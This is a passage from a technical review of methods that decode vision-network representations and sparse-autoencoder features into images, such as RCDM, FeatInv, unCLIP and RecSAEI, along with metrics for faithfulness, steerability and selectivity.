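To check the samples, Bordes and colleagues passed them back through the network and ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their representations were to each sample's. The photograph whose representation was used to generate the sample should rank first. Its average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four self-supervised networks and 5.65 for the network trained with labels. They attribute the difference to classification training, which gives all images of a class similar representations, so a small error can change which photograph is nearest.

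However, a rank of 1 means only that no other photograph is closer, and the sample may still be far from its target. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, measured this distance for 200 photographs and a ResNet50 trained with labels. The average squared distance between the representation of RCDM's image and the target was 277, compared with 70.7 for the nearest other photograph in the source collection. RCDM's images looked plausible, but searching existing photographs would, on average, have found a better match.

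Shirahama and colleagues argue that trained decoders have this problem because nothing checks the match while they generate an image. Their method uses an unmodified diffusion model. At every step, it estimates the finished image, computes that image's representation and adjusts the denoising to bring the representation closer to h. This reduced the average squared distance to 8.6, but each image took about two and a half hours. A close match did not guarantee a useful picture. In one test with CLIP, a generated image matched the representation of a grey fox very closely, yet people could not recognise a fox in it.

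Poor samples can also come from the decoder's training data. RCDM, trained on ImageNet photographs, failed to reconstruct the flat coloured maps that mark roads and cars in street scenes. Bordes and colleagues then trained another RCDM on such maps, using the same vision network, and its reconstructions were almost exact. The network's features therefore contained the information needed, even though the network had been trained only on ImageNet.

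### Decoders for CLIP embeddings

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes unCLIP, a system that uses a similar decoder to generate pictures from captions. One model takes the caption and predicts a CLIP image embedding, the single vector that CLIP computes for an image. A diffusion model then turns the embedding into a picture. For interpretability, one can skip the first step and decode the embedding of a real photograph. Researchers have since used decoders of this type to display sparse features.

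Ramesh and colleagues describe a photograph by its embedding z and a noise image x_T, which together reproduce it. They find x_T by running the denoising process backwards from the photograph, with z as the condition. Adding fresh noise during decoding produces variations of the photograph that differ in the details z does not determine. Keeping x_T and changing z edits the photograph while preserving much of what z leaves out. Like the supporting representation in VisCoIN, x_T may then preserve some of the property that the edit was meant to change.

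A picture decoded from an embedding can disagree with CLIP's prediction. Ramesh and colleagues used a photograph of an apple with a label that read "iPod". CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%, yet the decoder usually produced pictures of apples and never produced one of an iPod. The embedding evidently still contained information about the apple, even though the comparison with the two captions favoured the written word. The content a decoder can recover from a representation is therefore a poor guide to what a prediction depends on.

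They also used PCA to find the embeddings' main directions of variation, then decoded the embeddings using only 20 to 320 of these directions. One picture showed food and perhaps a container when decoded with few directions, and tomatoes and a bottle when decoded with more. The random noise was the same each time, so the differences came only from the added directions.

Diffusion decoders usually apply guidance. At each step, the model estimates the noise with and without the condition and exaggerates the difference. According to Ramesh and colleagues, this makes the pictures more realistic but less varied. Guidance therefore makes it harder to see what a representation ignores, because the samples cover fewer of the possible images.

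### FeatInv: keeping the spatial map

Pooled vectors and CLIP embeddings have no separate entries for different positions, so they are poorly suited to representing a concept that is active at one place in an image. The first version of *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, May 2025; revised January 2026) conditions a diffusion model on the whole feature map from just before pooling.

FeatInv uses MiniSD, a version of Stable Diffusion for images of 256 × 256 pixels, and keeps it frozen. It conditions MiniSD on the feature map through a ControlNet, a common add-on for guiding a trained diffusion model with a spatial input, such as a depth map. The ControlNet contains trainable copies of some of the diffusion model's blocks and adds their outputs to those of the originals. The connecting layers start at zero, so the combined model initially behaves exactly like MiniSD. For ResNet50,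 FeatInv interpolates the 7 × 7 × 2,048 feature map to a 32 × 32 grid, and a small convolutional network reduces it to 320 numbers per position. The text prompt is always "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image", so information about the photograph can come only from the feature map.

Training uses the ordinary noise-prediction loss, and, as with RCDM, no term compares the features of the generated image with h. Training took 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs for each vision network, and another layer of the same network would need a new decoder. The trained decoder takes about four seconds to generate an image.

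Neukirch and colleagues tested ResNet50 (an older convolutional network), ConvNeXt (a newer one), and SwinV2 (a vision transformer) on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared the feature maps of each photograph and its reconstruction by cosine similarity, taking the median over positions. They also checked whether the class predicted for the photograph was the network's top prediction for the reconstruction (top-1) or among its top five (top-5). For comparison, they trained decoders that received only the pooled vector, copied to every position.

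| Network | Condition | Cosine similarity | Top-5 | Top-1 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | feature map | 0.40 | 87% | 63% | 12.32 |
| ConvNeXt | feature map | 0.61 | 94% | 76% | 7.14 |
| SwinV2 | feature map | 0.57 | 95% | 81% | 11.56 |
| ResNet50 | pooled vector | 0.09 | 47% | 22% | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt | pooled vector | 0.18 | 42% | 18% | 31.01 |
| SwinV2 | pooled vector | 0.14 | 47% | 23% | 36.21 |

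Pictures generated from the feature map are realistic and usually show the right kind of object in the right place. The features match much less closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.61, or an angle of about 52 degrees between the two vectors. This figure would be easier to judge alongside the similarity between two different photographs of the same class.

Neukirch and colleagues conclude from the lower half of the table that pooled representations are unreliable for studying the structure of a network. But all three networks compute their prediction from the pooled vector, so if the decoder always produced an image with exactly the right pooled vector, top-1 agreement would be 100%. A rate of about 20% therefore means that the decoder made poor use of the vector, not that the vector lacked the information. A ControlNet is designed for spatial inputs, so copying one vector to every position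 may work poorly. The 37% of ResNet50 reconstructions that change the network's top prediction are also decoder errors, because the full feature map determines the prediction too.

ResNet50's reconstructions matched the colours and textures of the photographs less closely than the two newer networks' reconstructions did. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to the networks' representations. Results from a second ResNet50, trained with a more modern procedure, partly support this explanation. It had a cosine similarity of 0.50 and a top-1 rate of 68%, but its FID was worse, at 18.58.

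### Viewing a concept with FeatInv-Viz

FeatInv-Viz uses the decoder to show what a concept contributes to an image. Neukirch and colleagues take their concepts from a method called multi-dimensional concept discovery, which splits the vector at each position into parts from different subspaces:

h = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ + r

Here r is the remainder that no concept covers. To view concept k, the method multiplies hₖ by λ = 0.25, because lowering a concept worked better than raising it. This gives the altered map h′ = h − 0.75hₖ. The method then decodes h and h′ into images.

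For the two pictures to be comparable, their random noise has to match. Let G(h, s) be the picture decoded from h with random seed s, the number from which the computer generates all the noise in a run. If the two runs use different seeds, the difference between the pictures has two parts:

G(h′, s₂) − G(h, s₁) = [G(h′, s₂) − G(h, s₂)] + [G(h, s₂) − G(h, s₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the intervention, and the second is the effect of changing the noise. FeatInv-Viz uses the same seed for both pictures, so the second bracket is zero and the two pictures are identical at λ = 1.

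The first bracket still depends on the seed, since weakening a concept may remove a branch in one run and only darken it in another. Neukirch and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison with five seeds. At every pixel, they compute the distance between the colours of the two images in each pair, then take the median over the five pairs. If one pixel changes by 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and another by 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0, the second has the larger average (0.36 against 0.32) but the smaller median (0.1 against 0.4). The median is high only where most runs show a large change, so it will miss an effect that appears in a different place each time.

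The published example uses four photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue songbird, and three concepts from ConvNeXt's feature space. Weakening the first concept mainly changed the sky or background, weakening the second mainly changed the bird's head and breast, and weakening the third mainly changed the branches and leaves. Two of the three concepts for this class concern the bird's surroundings. This shows that ConvNeXt's feature map contains information about the surroundings, but not that the network uses it to identify the bird.

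The resulting map has 256 × 256 pixels, so it outlines the affected regions much more finely than an enlarged 7 × 7 heatmap would. But it records only the size of each change. The map could look much the same whether the blue feathers turned brown or lost their texture, and the viewer would have to compare the decoded pictures to tell which happened. The maps are also normalised, and values below 0.33 count as unaffected, so a concept with a weak effect can look as important as one with a strong effect.

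There may also be no image that the network would represent with a given altered feature map, but the diffusion model will still produce a picture. When Neukirch and colleagues blended the feature maps of two photographs, the reconstruction's features typically matched the blend least closely when the two maps were mixed equally. They suggest that such an average may not be meaningful in general, so they call for a way to detect feature maps outside the range that the decoder can handle.

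### Recognition by other networks

A generated image could produce the intended response in the network under study through patterns that people and other networks don't recognize. To check for this, Neukirch and colleagues gave each network's reconstructions to all three classifiers. They also had MiniSD generate images from text alone, using the name of each class and a broader category it belongs to, such as "tench" and "cyprinid". Each cell of the table gives top-5 and top-1 agreement.

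| Source of the images | Judged by ResNet50 | Judged by ConvNeXt | Judged by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 feature map | 87% / 63% | 85% / 60% | 87% / 65% |
| ConvNeXt feature map | 92% / 72% | 94% / 76% | 95% / 80% |
| SwinV2 feature map | 94% / 77% | 95% / 79% | 95% / 81% |
| Class name only | 89% / 68% | 92% / 71% | 93% / 72% |

The other classifiers recognise the reconstructions about as well as the source network does. This is good evidence that the images show real objects and don't depend on the quirks of one classifier.

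The score seems to depend on how close an image is to the original photograph, whichever network supplied the features. ResNet50's top-1 agreement was 77% for images made from SwinV2's features and only 63% for images made from its own. A high score is therefore not evidence that the images show how one particular network represents a photograph. The last row shows how little information a high score requires. Those images were made from text and have only the class in common with any particular photograph, yet ResNet50 recognised them slightly more often than its own reconstructions. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because an image made from text counts as correct if the classifier names the class in the prompt, while a reconstruction has to match the prediction for the photograph.

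What the diffusion model has learned about photographs can explain why the images transfer so well. Suppose ResNet50's features encoded only a small blue bird, while SwinV2 recognised indigo buntings by their beaks. The diffusion model would probably add a suitable beak, since the two go together in photographs, and SwinV2 would then recognise the species. Jones, Springer and colleagues describe a related problem with comparing networks in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*. Features that occur together in an image make networks appear more similar than they are, and the similarity falls when an inversion method isolates the features each network uses. A more specific test of FeatInv would compare feature maps instead of classes. If the decoder captures what is specific to ResNet50, images made from ResNet50's features should match ResNet50's feature maps more closely than images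 made from SwinV2's features do.

Shu avoids the problem by not using a learned image decoder. It traces a chosen feature back through the network's own layers, using the derivatives at the original photograph and a correction at each step that is fitted in advance. Setting the feature to zero gives an empty result, and using the derivatives from another photograph changes the result. Both outcomes are expected if the method depends on the feature and the network's computation. However, the output is only an estimate of the input structure associated with the feature, so it lacks the realism that is a generator's main advantage.

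## Changing one sparse feature and decoding the result

FeatInv-Viz weakens concepts that may each occupy a subspace of several dimensions. A sparse feature has only one direction, so changing it moves the activations along a fixed line, and a single formula describes the edit.

### The intervention formula

Let h be an activation vector, for one token or for a whole image. Let z be the activation of the chosen sparse feature and w its feature direction. Multiplying z by the scaling factor λ changes the vector to

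h′ = h + (λ − 1) z w

For h = (2, 1), z = 1.5, w = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 3, the change is 2 × 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), so h′ = (3.8, 3.4). At λ = 0, the formula subtracts the feature's whole contribution, which leaves (1.1, −0.2). Negative values of λ move the vector further in the direction of that subtraction, although a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU never outputs a negative activation.

Gu and colleagues add the change to the original activations. Changing the activation inside the sparse autoencoder and decoding its reconstruction would be simpler, but they reject this because the reconstruction contains errors in all dimensions. Suppose the autoencoder reconstructs h = (2, 1) as (1.7, 1.2), an error of (−0.3, 0.2). With λ = 3, the altered reconstruction is (3.5, 3.6), which includes the same error. Both methods change the vector by (1.8, 2.4). But if one decodes reconstructions,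 the altered and unaltered pictures both lack any detail the autoencoder has lost, while adding the change to the original activations keeps that detail.

Preserving the error has the same drawback as VisCoIN's supporting representation. The error may contain part of the property under study, which would then remain in the picture at λ = 0.

The formula also keeps only the other features' terms in the sum fixed. Their activations can still change if a sparse autoencoder receives h′ as input. In the basic version, the input to the ReLU of another feature j changes by (λ − 1) z (eⱼ · w), where eⱼ is that feature's row in the encoder matrix E. This change is zero only if eⱼ and w are orthogonal, so the activations of features for similar properties can change together.

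Some studies set the activation to a chosen value α instead of multiplying it. The change is then (α − z)w, which can switch on an inactive feature.

### First demonstrations with CLIP embeddings

The first demonstrations, in 2024, used CLIP's image embeddings and Kandinsky 2.2, an open-source diffusion model that can generate pictures from them. The sparse autoencoder was trained on the embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. It had 163,840 entries, of which about 58,000 were ever active. Its reconstructions explained 88% of the variance in the embeddings, but pictures decoded directly from the reconstructions were visibly poorer. Adding back what the autoencoder had lost reduced the problem, which supports the formula above.

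Each feature also got a reference picture, made by adding the feature to a standard template at 7.5 times its highest activation in the dataset. In one picture the template's subject was being held, in another it became an American robin, and in a third there were three of it. A human reviewer judged that 88% of 200 such pictures clearly showed the intended change. Some features left the template almost unchanged, and these tended to represent things like text or compression artefacts. The evidence is encouraging but informal, and because no picture in the dataset activates a feature this strongly, the results may partly reflect how Kandinsky handles extreme embeddings.

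A follow-up used a more varied set of five million pictures. About 60 features were active in a typical picture, and several often seemed to stand for the same thing, such as cats. This overlap makes it harder to intervene on single features, because removing one cat feature leaves the others in place. The follow-up therefore clustered the active features by direction and changed each cluster as a unit. Lowering the features for an animal made it smaller until it disappeared.

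### Features that are interpretable, steerable, or both

Raising a feature may not produce a clear change, even if the feature has a clear meaning in its top-activating images. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured these two properties separately for sparse autoencoders with 65,536 features, most of them trained on CLIP.

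The interpretability score comes from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to rate how well each word in a list fits each image in a large collection. It then compares these ratings with a feature's activations on the same images. The best-matching word becomes the feature's name, and the strength of the match is its score. A feature therefore scores poorly if the list has no word for what it responds to.

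To measure steerability, Kulkarni and colleagues start from a blank white image, set one feature to a high value, 50, and pass the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction to one of two generative models. They can decode the reconstruction itself because there is no photograph to preserve. The other features either keep their values for the white image or are all set to zero. LLaVA, which answers questions about images, describes the result in one word, and the score is the similarity in meaning between that word and the feature's name. unCLIP draws a picture, and the score is the picture's average DINOv2 similarity to the 16 images that most activate the feature.

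They count a feature as interpretable or steerable if it scores above the average for its dictionary:

| Features | LLaVA with CLIP | unCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable and steerable | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| Interpretable only | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Steerable only | 25.0% | 42.8% |
| Neither | 36.3% | 30.8% |

The percentages depend on the threshold. Replacing the steerability threshold for LLaVA with the average score of CLIP's individual neurons raised the share of features with both properties from 18.8% to 29.1%.

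A good match between a feature and a word hardly predicts whether raising the feature will have a recognisable effect. With unCLIP, 45% of the interpretable features were steerable, compared with 58% of the others. With LLaVA, the figures were 49% and 41%.

Steerable features were also a minority in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which used a different measure. Of 12,000 features in one layer, 1,322 passed the threshold for steerability and about 100 were perfectly steerable. In a sample of a quarter of the neurons and features, sparse features could steer towards about 550 of 5,000 words, while individual neurons could steer towards only about 50.

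#### Replacing the weak features

Kulkarni and colleagues then built an improved dictionary, the concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE). They removed the features with the lowest combined scores, which left about 30,000, and added entries for concepts on a user's list that the remaining features didn't cover. They trained only the new entries, both to reduce the reconstruction error that the removal caused and to match CLIP's ratings of how well each concept fits an image. Another training term favors reconstructions from which the same concept values can be recomputed, so that changing a concept detectably changes the activations.

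With unCLIP, interpretability rose by an average of 34.3% across two measures, and steerability by 2.1%. The CLIP-Dissect score rose from 0.058 to 0.092. With all other features set to zero, steerability rose very slightly, from 0.642 to 0.659.

Removing weak features alone raises the average, and separate scores for LLaVA suggest that this caused most of the improvement there. Interpretability was 0.154 for all the original features, 0.238 for those that remained and 0.244 for the complete CB-SAE. Steerability was 0.198, 0.263 and 0.261, respectively. The new features mainly extend the range of concepts. The original dictionary for LLaVA had a feature for only 55% to 73% of the concepts in two lists based on ImageNet, even though it had learned from ImageNet pictures.

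The two generative models also differed in which concepts could be steered. Across 1,329 concepts shared by the CB-SAEs for LLaVA and unCLIP, the correlation between steerability scores was only 0.06. The two dictionaries use different versions and layers of CLIP, so the generative models are not the only possible cause. Still, if raising a feature produces no recognisable change, the image decoder may be at fault, so this is weak evidence that the feature has no meaning.

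### An image decoder for patch tokens

Changing the spots on a bird's breast without changing the rest of the picture requires editing patch tokens and using an image decoder that accepts them as input. Gu and colleagues call their method for this RecSAEI (reconstructive SAE intervention). Its image decoder comes from a representation autoencoder, a type of model that Zheng, Ma and colleagues developed for image generation in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025).

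The encoder of a representation autoencoder is an existing vision network, such as DINOv2, whose weights stay frozen. Only the image decoder, itself a vision transformer, learns. Zheng and colleagues discard the [CLS] token, rescale each of an image's 256 patch tokens to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and train the decoder to rebuild the image x from the patch tokens. With x̂ for the reconstruction, the decoder minimises

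L₁(x̂, x) + a · LPIPS(x̂, x) + b · L_adv(x̂)

Here L₁ is the absolute pixel difference, L_adv is low when a discriminator classifies the reconstruction as a real image, and a and b are weights. Training takes 16 passes through ImageNet and adds the adversarial term halfway through. The reconstructions from DINOv2 had an FID of 0.49, compared with 0.62 for the autoencoder used in Stable Diffusion.

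A decoder trained only on the tokens of real photographs may handle altered tokens badly. Zheng and colleagues had this problem with tokens produced by a diffusion model, so they added random noise to the tokens during the decoder's training. The FID of the reconstructions worsened from 0.49 to 0.57, because the noise removes fine detail, but the FID of generated pictures improved from 4.81 to 4.28. The same training may help a decoder handle tokens altered by changing a feature, although a large change along one feature direction is quite different from random noise.

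#### How many layers the decoder should read

Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* that reconstruction improves if the decoder receives the sum of the tokens from several layers. They measured the match with the original by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic form of the mean squared error in which higher is better. The standard representation autoencoder, which uses only the last layer, scored 18.93, while summing 23 layers of DINOv3 gave 27.03. Typical pixel errors were therefore roughly 11% and 4% of the full range.

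Gu and colleagues use decoders that read only the last layer. This loses detail but suits an intervention near the end of the network. A sum over 23 layers would consist mostly of tokens computed before the intervention, which would still encode the original spots. The decoder might then draw the spots even after the intervention had removed them from the later layers.

#### What has changed since the early autoencoders

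RecSAEI thus returns to an autoencoder, the type of image decoder whose blurred pictures limited the early concept networks. The greatest difference is that its decoder receives far more information. FLINT's decoder rebuilt a small photograph from 36 numbers. In RecSAEI, the DINOv3 model's patch tokens contain 256 × 1,024 = 262,144 numbers, more than the image's 196,608 pixel values. Far fewer images share the same tokens, so the decoder has fewer possible images to average. Where some uncertainty remains, LPIPS and the adversarial term penalise blurred output.

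The decoder is also independent of the concepts. It learns from the network's activations, without any sparse autoencoder, and the intervention formula adds a change to those activations. A poor concept dictionary therefore can't blur the unaltered picture, so a sharp reconstruction is no evidence that the dictionary is good. In VisCoIN, by contrast, the picture depends largely on the concept activations.

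#### Why not a diffusion model

Gu and colleagues doubt repeated denoising, and they also object that connecting a recognition network to a diffusion model often requires separate training for each type of representation. The second objection is weak, because a representation autoencoder also needs a separate decoder for each vision network. The autoencoder's practical advantage is that trained decoders for DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 already exist.

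The doubts about denoising are better founded. The decoder of a representation autoencoder makes the picture in one pass without random noise, so the same tokens always give the same picture. Any difference between two pictures must therefore come from the edit, and there is no need to match seeds or average over several runs. Zheng and colleagues also describe reconstructions from large pretrained diffusion decoders as less faithful to the input. However, as with the decoder of Allakhverdov and colleagues, a single picture can't show which details the tokens determine, and the adversarial term rewards plausible detail even where the tokens don't determine it.

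### Editing a feature only where it is active

Gu and colleagues train their sparse autoencoders on the patch tokens of the second-to-last layer of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, with a separate autoencoder for each of four image collections: two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, about 32 of which are active in any one token.

Changing a feature at all 256 patches could alter regions where it is barely present. The method therefore ranks the patches by the feature's activation and selects the smallest set that accounts for at least 80% of the total activation, with a minimum of four patches. Suppose a spot feature has activations of 4, 3, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on six patches and 0 elsewhere. The top three add up to 8 out of 10, or 80%, but the method adds a fourth to meet the minimum. It then applies the formula to the tokens for these four patches. All the tokens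 pass through the network's last layer, and the image decoder turns the result into a picture.

For one SigLIP 2 feature, raising λ added green herbs to each of three different photographs.

The restriction keeps the edit mostly local, but self-attention in the last layer mixes the tokens, so a change to the breast can still affect other patches. Setting λ = 0 also does not remove the feature completely, because up to a fifth of its total activation may lie outside the selected patches. In the example, the two patches with an activation of 0.5 are not edited. Faint spotting there would result from the selection rule and would not be a reason to doubt the feature.

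### Tracing a [CLS] feature back to the patches

Classifiers on vision transformers often read the [CLS] token, so its features are closer to the prediction than those of a single patch. But the image decoder doesn't receive this token, so editing it after the last layer wouldn't change the picture. Gu and colleagues instead look for changes to the patches that raise the [CLS] feature.

They train another sparse autoencoder, with 4,096 features, on DINOv3's final [CLS] token. For a photograph in which a [CLS] feature has activation y, the method works as follows:

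1. It computes the gradient gₚ of y with respect to each patch token p in the second-to-last layer. This is the direction in which a small change to the token would raise y fastest.
2. It selects the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total length of the gradients.
3. For each patch feature k, it computes the sensitivity qₚₖ = gₚ · wₖ at every selected patch. This is the rate at which y rises as the token moves along the feature direction wₖ.
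4. It scores each patch feature by the sum of |zₚₖ qₚₖ| over the selected patches, where zₚₖ is the feature's activation, and keeps the K features with the highest scores.
5. At each selected patch, it adds up these K feature directions, weighted by their sensitivities: vₚ = Σₖ qₚₖ wₖ. It then rescales the vectors vₚ so that together they have length one, which gives uₚ.
6. It changes each selected token to h′ₚ = hₚ + s‖H‖uₚ, where ‖H‖ is the combined length of all patch tokens. The tokens pass through the last layer, and the image decoder produces the picture.

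At a strength of s = 0.03, the length of the total change is 3% of the length of the patch tokens taken together. A negative s should lower the [CLS] feature. Unlike λ, s is not a multiple of the feature's activation, so no fixed value of s doubles or removes the feature.

#### Why the scores include the activation

Suppose the gradient at a patch on a bird's neck is (0.5, 2). A feature for grey plumage has direction (1, 0) and activation 4. A feature for a dark collar has direction (0, 1) and activation 0, because this bird has no collar. The sensitivities are 0.5 for grey plumage and 2 for the collar, but the scores are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 0 × 2 = 0. With K = 1, the method therefore moves the token along (1, 0) and changes the grey plumage. Following the gradient would move the token mostly along (0, 1), towards a collar.

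Such cases are common. When Gu and colleagues ranked features by sensitivity alone and kept 128, 96% of them were inactive in all the selected patches. But activation affects only which features the method chooses, not their weights in step 5. If the grey-plumage feature is active at one selected patch, the method can also add it at another where it was absent.

If the K directions were perpendicular unit vectors, vₚ would be the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace they span. The method therefore follows the gradient but discards whatever the chosen features can't express. Keeping the discarded part can greatly increase the change in the final patch tokens. With an initial change of length 140.8, the plain gradient altered the patch tokens by 4,164 after the last layer, while the combination of 256 patch features altered them by 442. Pictures made with the plain gradient soon changed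 in lighting and overall appearance.

#### Neck colour and headlights

In one bird photograph, raising a [CLS] feature with this method gradually turned the neck from brown to grey with black spots, and the feature rose consistently when the pictures were re-encoded. For a feature found in car photographs, a positive s made the headlights of three cars taller and brighter.

In a published series of pictures of one bird, the changes were slight when K, the number of patch features, was small. They became stronger as K increased and levelled off at about 128. A viewer who names the [CLS] feature after the neck is therefore naming the joint effect of many patch features.

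### What a [CLS] feature consists of

The scores from step 4 also show which patch features support a [CLS] feature. For feature 143 of the [CLS] dictionary, which comes from a collection of bird photographs, the four highest-scoring patch features were:

| Patch feature | Score | Average activation | Rank by sensitivity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14716 | 79.1 | 340 | 3 |
| 10967 | 24.9 | 239 | 146 |
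| 9392 | 18.2 | 59 | 20 |
| 7323 | 16.4 | 33 | 51 |

Feature 14716 is more active around the bird than on it, like the "Elsewhere" concepts that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2. Changing only this feature altered nearly the whole picture. Other high-scoring features highlight different regions and represent properties such as colour and shape.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the "Elsewhere" feature is essential for representing the presence of an object. Its score reflects both its high activation and its sensitivity, which is the third highest. But it came first in all three of the [CLS] features they decomposed in detail, so it reveals little about how those features differ. Feature 10967 ranks where it does mainly because of its activation, since 145 other features have a higher sensitivity. Features further down the list probably carry more specific information.

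To check the scores, they changed patch features chosen by score or at random and measured how much the target [CLS] feature changed. The average change was 7.70 for the top-scoring features, 0.23 for randomly chosen active ones and 0.01 for the lowest-scoring ones. Top-scoring features tend to have large activations, so part of the difference comes from larger edits. Relative to the size of the edit, the effect was still 1.94% for top-scoring features and 0.20% for random ones. The scores therefore identify patch features that influence the target.

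Some of these influences may be negative. The scores use absolute values, so a patch feature that lowers the [CLS] feature can rank as high as one that raises it. For example, a patch feature for plain brown plumage could rank near the top of the list for a [CLS] feature for grey, spotted necks. Raising the [CLS] feature would then subtract the brown plumage feature. Interpreting the list therefore requires the sign of each sensitivity as well as the score.

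The decomposition also covers only the last layer. The [CLS] token receives information from the patches in every layer, but the gradients start from the patch tokens of the second-to-last layer, so they miss anything it received earlier. If DINOv3 had already transferred the colour of the neck to the [CLS] token several layers before, the neck's patch features could have low scores even though the [CLS] feature depended on them. Repeating the analysis at earlier layers could reveal such cases, but each layer would need its own sparse autoencoder.

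## Whether the network responds to the edited image as intended

Editing a concept changes the activations by a known amount, but the decoded picture can lose, exaggerate or replace that change. Researchers therefore pass the picture back through a network and measure the response in several ways. A concept can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four measures that can disagree

Faithfulness is how far the concepts that supposedly matter for a prediction change it when someone removes them. Consistency is how far one concept produces the same kind of visual change in different images. The re-encoding response is the change in a concept's own activation when the edited picture goes back through the network. Selectivity compares this response with the responses of the other concepts:

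selectivity = |change in the target concept| / average |change in the other concepts|

At a selectivity of 1, the target has moved no more than an average concept.

Suppose a concept in a classifier stands for the beak in some birds and the wing bars in others, and the classifier uses both features to identify species. Removing the concept lowers the probability of the right species, so the concept is faithful. It is not consistent, because raising it changes different parts of different birds. Another concept may respond to spots in photographs but give every decoded picture a green cast when raised. This change is consistent, but the concept's activation will not rise when the green picture is re-encoded.

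An edit can also produce the right re-encoding response without being selective. If the spot activation rises by 2 while the others change by 2 on average, the selectivity is only 1. An edit that lowers the spot activation when it should raise it can still have a high selectivity, because the formula ignores signs. A selective concept may also not be faithful. If an age classifier has a concept for glasses that does not affect its score, raising the concept may add glasses and change little else, but removing it will not change the predicted age.

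### Faithfulness in VisCoIN

Parekh and colleagues measure faithfulness on generated images. For a photograph that VisCoIN assigns to class c, they set every concept whose relevance exceeds a threshold τ to zero. The generator draws one picture x̃ from the full set of concept activations and another, x̃₀, from the reduced set. The score is the fall in the probability that VisCoIN's predictor g gives to class c:

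faithfulness = g(x̃)_c − g(x̃₀)_c

If the probability is 0.80 for the first picture and 0.55 for the second, the score is 0.25. The table gives the median over 1,000 test images. For the random baseline, Parekh and colleagues removed as many concepts as for VisCoIN but chose them at random.

| Dataset | τ | Random | FLINT | FLAEM | VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.254 | 0.091 | 0.267 |
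| CelebA-HQ | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.201 | 0.151 | 0.171 |
| CelebA-HQ | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.074 |
| CUB-200 | 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.004 | < 0.001 | 0.251 |
| CUB-200 | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.002 | < 0.001 | 0.146 |
| CUB-200 | 0.4 | 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.161 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.2 | 0.016 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.118 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.4 | 0.002 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.034 |

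On faces, each of the three systems scores highest at one threshold. On birds and cars, only VisCoIN's relevant concepts have more effect than random ones. The random baseline is fairly easy to beat. Training penalises large activations, so many randomly chosen concepts are probably close to zero already, and removing them barely changes the image. A stricter baseline would remove random concepts with the same total activation as the relevant ones.

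In an average bird class, about 27 concepts have a relevance above 0.2, so the median fall of 0.146 is the joint effect of removing many concepts. It does not show that any single one, such as the red-eye concept, matters by itself.

#### Pictures that have already lost the class

Removing a concept can lower the probability of the original class only if that probability is high enough to begin with. VisCoIN's accuracy on birds drops from 79% on photographs to 58% on its own reconstructions, and FLINT's accuracy on reconstructions is 4.5%. FLINT therefore misclassifies most reconstructed birds before any concept is removed, and the probability of the original class is probably near zero from the start. Its score of 0.002 is good evidence that its decoder doesn't preserve the class, but poor evidence that its predictor ignores the concepts.

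A second test has the same limitation. Parekh and colleagues set all concept activations to zero, then restored progressively more of the most active ones and measured accuracy on the generated birds at each stage. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.407 for VisCoIN and 0.042 for FLINT.

Concepts can also be tested without a picture, by removing them and recomputing the prediction directly, as Sarkar and colleagues did with FLAEM. In VisCoIN, the score of a class is a sum of contributions, so removing a concept that contributes 3 necessarily lowers the score by exactly 3. The test with pictures is more demanding because the generator has to draw something that the classifier recognises. But its result then depends on both the concepts and how the generator and the concept translator turn activations into pictures.

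### The effect of training the pictures to satisfy the classifier

Parekh and colleagues trained VisCoIN on birds with four values of γ, the weight of the loss that penalises a picture if the original classifier f classifies it differently from the photograph. They measured faithfulness at τ = 0.2:

| γ | LPIPS | MSE | FID | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.520 | 0.142 | 13.11 | 0.001 |
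| 0.1 (standard) | 0.545 | 0.161 | 15.85 | 0.146 |
| 0.2 | 0.607 | 0.192 | 8.84 | 0.236 |
| 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.209 | 11.54 | 0.240 |

Without the loss, the reconstructions were closest to the photographs in both MSE and LPIPS, but faithfulness was close to zero. Larger weights raised faithfulness but made the reconstructions less like the photographs. Parekh and colleagues chose a weight of 0.1 because they needed viewers to still recognise the original bird.

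When γ is zero, the pictures probably no longer contain the information that identifies the species. LPIPS and pixel error give little weight to a small eye or a thin wing bar, so a generator can lose these details with almost no increase in either measure. The classifier loss penalizes losing them, and StylEx has a similar loss for the same reason. The predictor is unlikely to have stopped using its concepts, because it computes the class from the concept activations, without using the picture, and a separate loss still trains it to match f.

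Parekh and colleagues suggest a less favourable explanation for the high scores. A large γ may push the system to generate "spurious features captured by the classifier", which lead to the right prediction even though the picture remains far from the photograph. If so, removing a concept could lower the probability by removing a pattern that the translator had learned to add because it helped produce that prediction. The viewer might see the bird's eye change while the classifier responded to something else in the picture.

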